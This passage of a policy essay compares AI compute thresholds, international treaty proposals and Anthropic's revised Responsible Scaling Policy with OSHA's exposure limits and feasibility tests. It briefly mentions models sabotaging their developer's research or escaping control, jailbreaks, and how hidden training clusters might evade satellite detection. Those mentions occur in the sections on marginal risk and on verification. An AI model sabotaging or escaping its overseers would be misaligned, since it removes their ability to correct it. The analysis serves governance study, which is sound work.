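The number of models above the European threshold did grow quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first, in 2023. By 2025 there were about 30, according to *Summary* (2026), a short account of a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Because one company may have trained several models, these counts do not directly test the prediction about companies.

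A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time, while an exposure limit applies to every employer that uses the substance from the day it takes effect. Better algorithms also make the models below the threshold more capable, so wider coverage does not necessarily mean the threshold has become stricter.

### Sparing small developers

Legislators often use thresholds to spare small organizations from burdens. Bommasani and colleagues cite OSHA, which partially exempts businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping logs of injuries and illnesses. OSHA's exposure limits have no such exemption. Small plating shops have to meet the chromium limit, and their weak finances affected the rule only by leading OSHA to set a higher limit for everyone. With compute thresholds, cost mainly affects which developers have any duties.

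SB 1047 did this openly by measuring size in dollars. Its $100 million threshold was very close to Jack Clark's estimate of the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run, so in 2024 the two tests would have picked out roughly the same models. As computation gets cheaper, $100 million buys a larger training run, so a dollar threshold exempts ever larger models, while smaller companies can afford to reach a fixed FLOP threshold.

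A revenue test is harder to defend on safety grounds. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size because small organizations can build influential and potentially risky models, as China's DeepSeek did. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by measures such as headcount. A size test alone could also catch a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

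SB 53 avoids the second problem by combining revenue with compute. The first problem remains, because a well-funded start-up could spend $100 million on a training run before it has much revenue. This gap may be narrow in practice, but a developer's low revenue would not make its model less dangerous. OSHA's approach is better on this point because a worker's protection does not depend on the employer's size.

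The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, proposed triggers based on a company's annual spending on AI research or computation. Spending is closer than revenue to what a regulator cares about, and the rule would still cover a start-up that spends heavily but has few sales. The paper also argues that some dangers, such as the theft of algorithmic secrets and sabotage of internal safety systems by insiders, come from a developer's activities as a whole. A threshold attached to a single model fits these risks poorly.

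How much an exemption would save a small developer depends on the duty it removes. Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies already produce much of the information a disclosure law would require, so sharing it costs relatively little. Their argument is general, whereas OSHA had to estimate what each chromium limit would cost each industry.

If a set of duties cost $1 million per model, it would, on Jack Clark's estimates, add roughly 1% to the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run, 10% at 10^25 and 100% at 10^24. Cost is therefore a weak argument against reporting duties at the American threshold, but a serious one against extending expensive testing to much smaller models.

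Compute thresholds also have practical advantages mostly unrelated to cost. A developer can forecast compute, so it knows before training which rules it must follow. Outsiders who operate or monitor the data center may also be able to check the figure. Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier New York law on AI, under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered and many concluded they had nothing to report.

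### Closer to an action level than an exposure limit

The compute threshold in the EU AI Act works like the action level in OSHA's benzene standard, above which employers had to monitor exposure and offer medical examinations. The Act has no compute figure that works like the standard's exposure limit.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler recommend that developers notify the authorities when they cross a compute threshold, and that model evaluations and risk assessments then help determine which safeguards the model needs. Bommasani and colleagues agree that compute should never be the only test.

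OSHA judged that monitoring below its action level was not worth the expense, and governments make the same kind of judgment when they use compute thresholds to leave smaller models unexamined. This is a reasonable way to decide where to require paperwork and testing, and a government can adopt it without letting feasibility determine how much danger to permit.

OSHA set its action level at half its exposure limit. A compute trigger has no corresponding upper limit, so nobody can say how far below the dangerous level it is, or whether it is below that level at all.

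Compute figures alone don't show whether a legal threshold is less protective than expert advice, because the thresholds can trigger different rules. MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, while the EU begins additional scrutiny at 10^25. This tenfold difference does not mean that the EU permits ten times as much danger. The EU sets no upper limit on compute, so in that respect the difference is much larger than tenfold, but it requires developers above its threshold to manage the risk in other ways.

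The monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft, 10^22 FLOP, is the closer match to the European trigger and is a thousand times lower. The comparison is still inexact, because developers above this threshold would need permission before training. What a threshold requires matters as well as its level, since a low threshold that requires only a form can protect people less than a high one that requires serious testing.

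### Proposals to prohibit large training runs

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines whether governments could enforce eight proposed international AI agreements. Four specify compute thresholds, and the other four concentrate on verification. The four with thresholds are Al Ramiah's proposal, MIRI's proposal, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), which argues that developers do not know how to control AI that matches or exceeds human ability. Two of the proposals also limit how fast a computing cluster may run, measured in FLOP per second.

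| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Licensing or monitoring above | Cluster speed prohibited above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second |

The highest ceiling among the four proposals is a thousand times the lowest, although all four aim to prevent catastrophe. By comparison, OSHA's butadiene limit is about 170 times the limit NIOSH recommended.

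Al Ramiah and colleagues take 10^25 FLOP from other regulatory proposals as an example of an initial ceiling. They focus mainly on how to build a system that could halt training above whatever number governments choose. They suggest that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the ceiling. The panel could lower it whenever a new model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. This procedure could keep the ceiling up to date, but the panel would still need another basis for the first number.

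### Miotti's cap of 2023

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier proposal, set the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP, around the size of ChatGPT. It recommended that only a single international laboratory be allowed to train larger models. Companies would be able to train models between a second, lower threshold and the ceiling if they first convinced a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low.

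Miotti gave several reasons for choosing 10^24 FLOP. An old forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec suggested that computers would match the processing power of the human brain in the 2020s. GPT-4 had already scored at the 90th percentile on the bar exam. Some leaders of AI companies expected human-level AI within a few years, and new algorithms kept getting more out of the same compute. The vast majority of AI development also needed far less than 10^24 FLOP.

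Most of these are reasons to think danger was close, and they would support 10^23 or 10^25 about equally well. The last reason, cost, favors a ceiling just above the amount of compute most developers use, so that work such as cancer detection can continue undisturbed.

A companion draft, *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, would require countries to ban the civilian or military development, deployment, possession and use of AI systems above a compute ceiling. If they set the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP today, the ban would cover the 50 to 100 models that had already passed that level by mid-2025. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, reports that the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the threshold.

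By 2025, Miotti and colleagues had raised the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. There was a good reason to raise it, since two more years of experience had shown that models above 10^24 did not cause a catastrophe. But algorithms had also improved, which by itself would call for a lower ceiling. The growth of the industry probably influenced the new number, because the old one would by then have prohibited dozens of existing models. If so, cost affected the ceiling even though the proposal's purpose was to prevent extinction.

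### How MIRI chose 10^24

MIRI explains its reasoning in more detail than the other groups. Its draft treaty would begin with the United States and China and prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers could keep using older models trained with more compute than that, but any further training of those models would be limited to 10^23 FLOP.

For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and use only training methods on an approved list. The treaty would also restrict research into more powerful or more efficient general-purpose AI, because better algorithms would otherwise make the compute ceiling gradually less effective. Special permissions could cover safety tests, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

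MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* states the goal of letting the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe. MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain the model. MIRI proposes limiting compute instead because that can be done before training.

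MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute would produce a superintelligence or an AI that can automate AI research. It compares the situation to driving in fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. It judged that the frontier models of 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, though possibly close, and set the ceiling well below them. Well-known models just behind the frontier would also have exceeded the ceiling, including DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP).

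Toxicologists sometimes set a limit by taking the highest dose at which they have observed no harm and dividing it by a safety factor. A training-compute ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is similar. About 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025 without causing a catastrophe, so the ceiling includes a safety factor of at least ten.

MIRI meant part of that margin to be temporary. It expected the treaty to take effect one or two years later and cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 with 10^24 FLOP after about 15 months.

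Uncertainty supports caution, but it cannot settle how large the safety factor should be. MIRI says it is not attached to the exact numbers and that treaty negotiators should examine them much more closely. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the treaty would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and give up America's technological lead. They consider these losses justified because they regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable. A reader who puts the chance far lower, or who thinks a higher ceiling would prevent most of the danger, could accept MIRI's method and still choose a limit of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

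Burden had more influence on the lower threshold. MIRI set it at 10^22 FLOP partly so that hobbyists and ordinary computer users would not cross it by accident. A cluster of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, takes about a week to perform that many operations. Such a cluster cost around $500,000 in 2025 and is about the size a well-funded university laboratory owns. Anyone with more computing power than this cluster would have to keep it in a monitored facility. In MIRI's proposed treaty, much as in OSHA's benzene standard, burden is a reason to limit who must be monitored.

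MIRI's treaty would also let the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately for 30 days if waiting posed a security risk. After that, the change would need the approval of an executive council on which the United States and China each had a veto. OSHA's emergency limit for vinyl chloride similarly protected workers while the agency wrote a permanent rule. But OSHA could make its permanent rule over the industry's objections, while the treaty's technical body could not overrule either government.

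### What inspectors could verify

The technological feasibility of a chemical exposure limit depends on whether employers can bring exposure down to it. Any developer can comply with a compute ceiling by training a smaller model, so the technical difficulty is in how governments detect violations. MIRI considered this difficulty but decided not to give it much weight. It noted that a run using 100,000 chips and 10^26 FLOP is far more noticeable than one using 1,000 chips and 10^24 FLOP, which favors a higher ceiling. It also acknowledged that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters as small as 16 chips.

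Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably identify a data center with at least 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs large, distinctive cooling equipment. Smaller facilities are harder to detect because one with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a shipping container. The 10,000-chip threshold comes from a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller facilities. However, if a government is deliberately hiding a facility, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice.

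An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at full speed, so these sizes can be converted into training compute. The table shows how long a cluster would take to reach each proposed ceiling with every chip running at that speed. Real training runs would take roughly twice as long.

| Ceiling | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | 12 days | 28 hours |
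| 10^25 FLOP | 20 years | 4 months | 12 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 200 years | 3 years | 4 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2,000 years | 32 years | 3 years |

A hidden cluster just too small for satellites to identify could exceed MIRI's ceiling in about two days of realistic use, but would need about eight months to reach 10^26 FLOP. If governments judged feasibility by what satellites can detect, much as OSHA judges it by what ventilation can achieve, they would set the ceiling at about 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times MIRI's.

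The proposal by Miotti and colleagues fits this test well. Its speed limit of 10^19 FLOP per second corresponds to about 10,000 H100s, so a cluster at the limit would need more than three years to reach the prohibited 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, so a cluster at that limit could reach the same ceiling in about four months.

Besides using satellites, governments could track new chips from the factory, because a handful of companies make the essential components, and require owners to declare the chips they already have. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research that traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. The researchers conclude that tracking new chips and supervising declared ones would still be workable under a lower ceiling, though more expensive, but that finding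 hidden chips would not.

The comparison with OSHA partly favors MIRI. OSHA set its vinyl chloride limit below any level plants had achieved, and the industry found ways to comply. A strict treaty could similarly encourage governments to develop better verification. *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that would stop working unless an authority kept renewing their license. Scher and colleagues expect secure controls of this general kind to take two to five years to develop.

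The lead smelters never met their limit, but workers there still benefited from respirators and better hygiene. A treaty has fewer backup protections. If one government secretly trains a forbidden model, the others' restraint may not protect anyone, and any government that suspects this is happening has less reason to comply.

Nobody has yet applied OSHA's economic test to these ceilings in comparable detail. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and commercial obstacles out of their analysis and warn that these obstacles may prevent enforcement before the technical limits do.

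### The missing health-based figure

None of these proposals contains a compute figure comparable to the exposure limits that NIOSH and ACGIH recommend. To produce one, researchers would have to estimate how the probability of serious harm rises with training compute, then find the amount of compute at which that probability becomes unacceptable. OSHA could estimate the equivalent relationship for chromium by fitting a line to decades of data on lung cancer deaths among workers whose exposure researchers had estimated.

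According to MIRI, the same calculation does not work for AI. "Scaling laws" predict how a model's error in guessing text falls as its developer uses more compute. That error does not directly measure safety, so researchers would first have to connect it to performance on tests, and then connect the tests to what the model can do in the world. The laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both have been improving rapidly. Even a perfect forecast of capability would not show how likely people are to misuse the model or how well society could respond.

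MIRI's threshold of 10^24 FLOP is the closest to health-based advice, because MIRI started from the danger and gave little weight to how easy the limit would be to enforce or what it would cost industry. It most resembles the case for keeping vinyl chloride exposure as low as possible, which OSHA could turn into a specific limit by choosing the lowest concentration its instruments could detect. For compute, "as low as possible" would mean training no models at all, which none of these groups proposes.

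Without a risk-based figure, nobody can calculate how much protection a government gives up when it considers cost or feasibility. Critics can still argue that a particular compute threshold leaves dangerous models unexamined, or that the duties that apply above it are too weak. They would need to support those objections with evidence about the models and the duties, because the difference between two FLOP thresholds doesn't show either problem.

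## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: company plans and industry-wide recommendations

Capability thresholds are more comparable to exposure limits than compute thresholds are. Since February 2026, the AI company Anthropic has published two lists of safeguards: those it thinks the whole industry would need to adopt to keep catastrophic risk low, and those it plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do. The gap between the lists resembles the gap between a limit that NIOSH recommends on health grounds and the limit that OSHA finds feasible.

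### The policy before 2026

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, Anthropic promised stricter safeguards if a model gained a specified dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, which Anthropic activated in May 2025, combines filters that block dangerous requests and answers with better protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic (2026) explains that it left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, intending to define them as models approached them.

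Anthropic also promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If it could not build the safeguards in time, it would have to stop. As written, this was stricter than OSHA's feasibility standard and closer to the American rule for nuclear plants, which must provide adequate protection whatever the cost, or shut down.

But the promise had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organization GovAI, traces the clause's history. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, but Anthropic would then have to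 press the US government to act. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the pause was unconditional.

### The two lists in version 3

Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the implied pause and divided the old requirements between the two lists. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". The table summarizes the entries for two thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

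| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to the most likely routes to such a weapon, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make a strong argument that even well-funded groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
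| Models can fully automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it | Pursue ambitious security research, record and analyze all critical development work, test models for dangerous tendencies, and publish externally reviewed Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that neither outside users, including those backed by leading states, nor company insiders, nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe |

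For both thresholds, Anthropic expects developers would need security roughly equal to Security Level 4 on the research organization RAND's five-level scale. Williams and Freund describe this level as protection against states trying to steal model weights. Anthropic recommends it for the industry but does not promise to reach it. Earlier versions of the policy had made it a commitment, called the ASL-4 security standard, though Anthropic had never clearly defined that standard.

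The gap is clearest for new biological weapons. Anthropic built the ASL-3 protections mainly against people with modest resources and expertise, but the threshold describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs. A model could therefore cross the threshold while Anthropic was committed at minimum only to safeguards designed for weaker attackers. Anthropic may exceed that minimum, just as an employer may keep the air cleaner than OSHA requires.

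For a lower threshold, which covers help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own industry-wide recommendation. Its plans fall short of its recommendations only where the recommended safeguards become difficult. Similarly, OSHA's silica limit matches the one NIOSH recommends, while its butadiene limit is far higher than NIOSH's.

Anthropic's old policy started from strict safeguards, which the company could lower if rivals did not adopt similar ones. According to Williams and Freund, the new policy starts from weaker safeguards, and Anthropic will adopt stronger ones only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Two commitments to delay development put this into practice. If Anthropic is about to have a model that crosses the AI-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no rival will soon match it, it must delay until it can make a strong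 argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its rivals at that level can make such an argument, it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not know enough to tell whether either situation applies. Companies seldom disclose the abilities of unreleased models, so clear evidence will probably be rare.

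A third commitment resembles OSHA's practice of judging feasibility by what firms already do. If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to do so, though it will not necessarily delay a model.

### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic's main argument is that a company that stops to build safeguards may not make anyone safer, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If the others continue, those with the weakest protections determine the pace of development, and the company that stopped loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

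Anthropic also found its thresholds more ambiguous than expected. By early 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial did not settle whether it was. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the uncertain evidence was a weak argument for action, and American politics had turned against regulation.

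The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that a model had not crossed a high threshold, because declaring that it had would mean adopting very expensive safeguards or pausing. Koessler and colleagues had warned of the same bias in risk estimates. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgments, but that he had felt enormous pressure to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities.

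Karnofsky bases his defense of the new policy on how the old one worked inside the company. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to "jailbreak", or trick into giving forbidden help, because many departments had to cooperate on a goal that was difficult but achievable. But he saw no plausible way to meet the later levels' goal of protecting model weights from state-backed thieves within about two years, except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's work almost as severely. Staff could either put resources into long shots or make small improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

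He also doubted that a pause would alert the world. Anthropic would probably reach the point where it could no longer show that its models were safe long before it could show others that they were dangerous. In his view, a company that paused between those two points would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

These reasons are stronger for some safeguards than for others. Anthropic illustrates the difficulty of the higher security levels with RAND's finding that Security Level 5, the highest, is "currently not possible". But Anthropic recommends Level 4, without promising it, and RAND's finding does not show that Level 4 is out of reach. Karnofsky argues that reaching that kind of protection quickly would cause too much delay. A a safeguard that a company could achieve by slowing down is feasible as the Supreme Court defined the word in the Cotton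 Dust case, "capable of being done". Whether the company could survive the delay is a separate question, closer to OSHA's economic test.

### The assessment by Williams and Freund

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. Their main worry was losing the commitment to pause. They argued that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that breaking the commitment would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and explains why it is continuing would, in their view, have much less effect. They gave this objection limited weight because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and because of the escape clause.

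They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises but not the new reporting. They argued that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it had.

In the policy's favor, they point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and added two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists nonbinding goals that Anthropic will grade itself on. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some that only its staff can use. At the time, no other leading developer explained its decisions to go ahead in such a structured way.

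Williams and Freund saw three options for Anthropic: keep the promise and pause, keep it and invoke the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last, because a company should be honest about its constraints. But their list omits a narrower promise, such as a time-limited delay whenever a specified safeguard is missing. Karnofsky argues that nobody can write conditions for a pause that will still make sense when they apply. That is a serious difficulty, but Anthropic wrote two such conditions for its rivals' conduct, so it could have tried to write one for its own safeguards. Williams and Freund also proposed less demanding promises, including minimum staffing for the safety goals and board approval for releasing very capable models.

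### How far the comparison with OSHA goes

Anthropic's recommendations are the closest a frontier developer has come to health-based advice, because they are based on the danger rather than on what one company can manage. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the levels' purpose. OSHA, by contrast, must by law enforce a weaker limit when it finds that industry cannot reach a safer one, and NIOSH has to publish the safer figure separately.

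However, OSHA raises the permitted exposure, while Anthropic is supposed to leave the capability threshold alone and promise less when a model crosses it. The advantage of separating the two lists is that a company that weakens its required response still has to declare that a model is dangerous, and critics can ask what it is doing about the danger. If the company raised the threshold instead, outsiders might never learn that the model is dangerous.

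Anthropic has also changed its thresholds. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) removed a threshold for models that could automate an entry-level researcher's job, which had required a written case that the company had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new biological weapons. Version 3.0 had covered models that significantly help an expert-backed team, but the current text requires a model to substitute for the experts, which makes the threshold harder to cross. Another change makes it easier to cross, because a weapon now counts if it could do as much damage as COVID-19, whereas Version 3.0 required far more. Anthropic's reasons for these revisions had more to do with definitions than cost.

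OSHA and Anthropic also differ in who decides what is feasible. OSHA holds hearings, publishes its evidence and can lose in court to a union or an employer. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, judge whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. Anthropic also wrote the safety recommendations, whereas NIOSH does not work for the firms its recommendations cover. The vinyl chloride case is a warning about relying on companies' own estimates, because the manufacturers knew their plants better than anyone and still underestimated what they could achieve. Anthropic's judgment about Security Level 4 may be sound, but no outside body has tested it in the same way.

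When OSHA judges whether an industry can afford a limit, it assumes that every firm will face the same rule. Anthropic's main constraint, by contrast, is that its rivals may not adopt the same safeguards. A legal limit on all of them would partly remove that constraint, so the company's plan shows what one developer thinks it can do alone, which may be much less than the industry could do together.

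Karnofsky wants the greatest reduction in risk for each unit of business cost and objects to safeguards that cost a lot for a modest gain. This is a comparison of costs and benefits, not a feasibility test, and the Supreme Court ruled out this kind of comparison for exposure limits in 1981. A feasibility standard would require Anthropic to adopt every safeguard it could without endangering its position, including some that Karnofsky would reject as poor value.

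### Risk measured against rivals

The policy also lets Anthropic cite marginal risk, the danger its models add to a world that already contains other companies' models. If it concludes that AI's overall risk is high but continues partly because its own contribution is small, it must describe its competitors' models and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and report what it did to encourage regulation. If its small contribution is a major reason for continuing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must approve the Risk Report.

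Other developers have similar clauses. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a highly dangerous system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. OpenAI's clause is more demanding because it lists conditions and sets a minimum relative to the rival. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to Anthropic's two lists, but it does not separately list what the company will do alone.

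Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the safety frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warns that measuring risk relative to competitors in this way could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time. Suppose existing models create a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe, and four companies each plan a release that adds 0.2 percentage points. Each can truthfully say that its model adds little to the existing danger. After all four releases the chance is 1.8%, and the next company measures its own contribution against that higher figure.

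A company can argue that its safeguards do little good if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. This is a good argument about misuse, provided a rival's model is as capable and as easy to exploit. It is much weaker for the risk that a company's own models might sabotage its research or escape its control, because a rival's unsafe model adds to that risk rather than replacing it. Marginal risk is therefore a more reasonable basis for relaxing filters on chemistry questions than for relaxing supervision of models inside the company.

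Models with openly published weights make the problem worse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer cannot take such a model back once others have downloaded it. A single careless release can therefore permanently raise the baseline for every other company, and careful companies can do little to lower it.

An employer cannot justify polluted air by showing that another factory's air is worse. OSHA can disregard the other factory because each factory's workers breathe their own employer's air. AI developers share part of the risk they create, so there is some force to a developer's argument that its competitors' safeguards matter too, but the shared risk also gives each developer a reason to wait for the others to act.

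All twelve companies also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. The pre-2026 version of Anthropic's framework had the highest overall score, at 34%. OSHA's chromium limit permitted a large risk, but the agency published its estimate of the deaths, so the public could dispute it.

### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code of Practice

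The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires more explicit criteria. A developer of a model with systemic risk can sign the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act, and must then give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that the framework must include criteria, with a safety margin, for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

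The margin has to cover the possibility that a model becomes more capable after the developer tests it, that the tests fail to bring out its full abilities, and that users find ways around the safeguards. If the risk is still unacceptable with safeguards in place, the developer must add more, hold the model back or withdraw it. A developer that goes ahead must explain why in a report on the model.

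Under the Code, uncertainty is a reason for more caution, whereas a competitor clause allows less caution when others behave badly. But the Code lets each company choose its own criteria, while in American aviation the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers often leave out the safety margin and apply thresholds so differently that outsiders struggle to compare their decisions.

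Legal enforcement can also give companies a reason to publish only targets they are sure to meet. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for a large developer that violates its own published framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for its legal duties and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

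### The AI-research threshold in November 2026

The policy had its first major test when Anthropic's models began to speed up the company's own research. Anthropic considers the AI-research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the previous rate for reasons that probably involve automated research.

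Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose developers normally use three times as much compute each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which together have the effect of nine times as much compute. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9, or 81 times. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and progress must seem likely to keep accelerating. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI.

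In August, Anthropic reported that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the confidential version of the report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's public statement was correct, but readers could not have told from it how close the figure was to the threshold. On November 5, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking the models had not.

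METR published a broader assessment the same day, based on 11 weeks of work and interviews with about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

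Anthropic told prospective investors on November 10, in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale, that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the expected course of the company's research.

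The announcement gives some support to Karnofsky's argument about incentives. Under the old policy, declaring this threshold met could have forced a long pause, so Anthropic would have had a strong reason to wait for conclusive evidence. Under the new policy, it declared the threshold met on the basis of a forecast. But the policy change may not fully explain the declaration. Companies risk legal liability if they mislead investors in a prospectus, and METR had just published findings that would have made a denial awkward.

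Outsiders cannot easily check the decision. The prospectus did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions existed. Its access had improved since October, when Anthropic could veto a METR review of another part of the August report, although Anthropic did not veto the review or remove anything. In a challenge to an OSHA limit, by contrast, both sides can examine the record the agency relied on.

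Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to its own plan, including the security research, the record-keeping and outside review of its Risk Reports, but not to Security Level 4. Anthropic must delay a model only in the two situations that depend on its rivals, and outsiders cannot tell from the prospectus whether either applies. On November 10 the company said it was still "evaluating the implications".

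### The training delay

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. No safety or security incident had prompted the decision, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

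Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. That comparison shows how much Anthropic gave up, but the gain in safety depends on how much it improves its security and alignment during those weeks.

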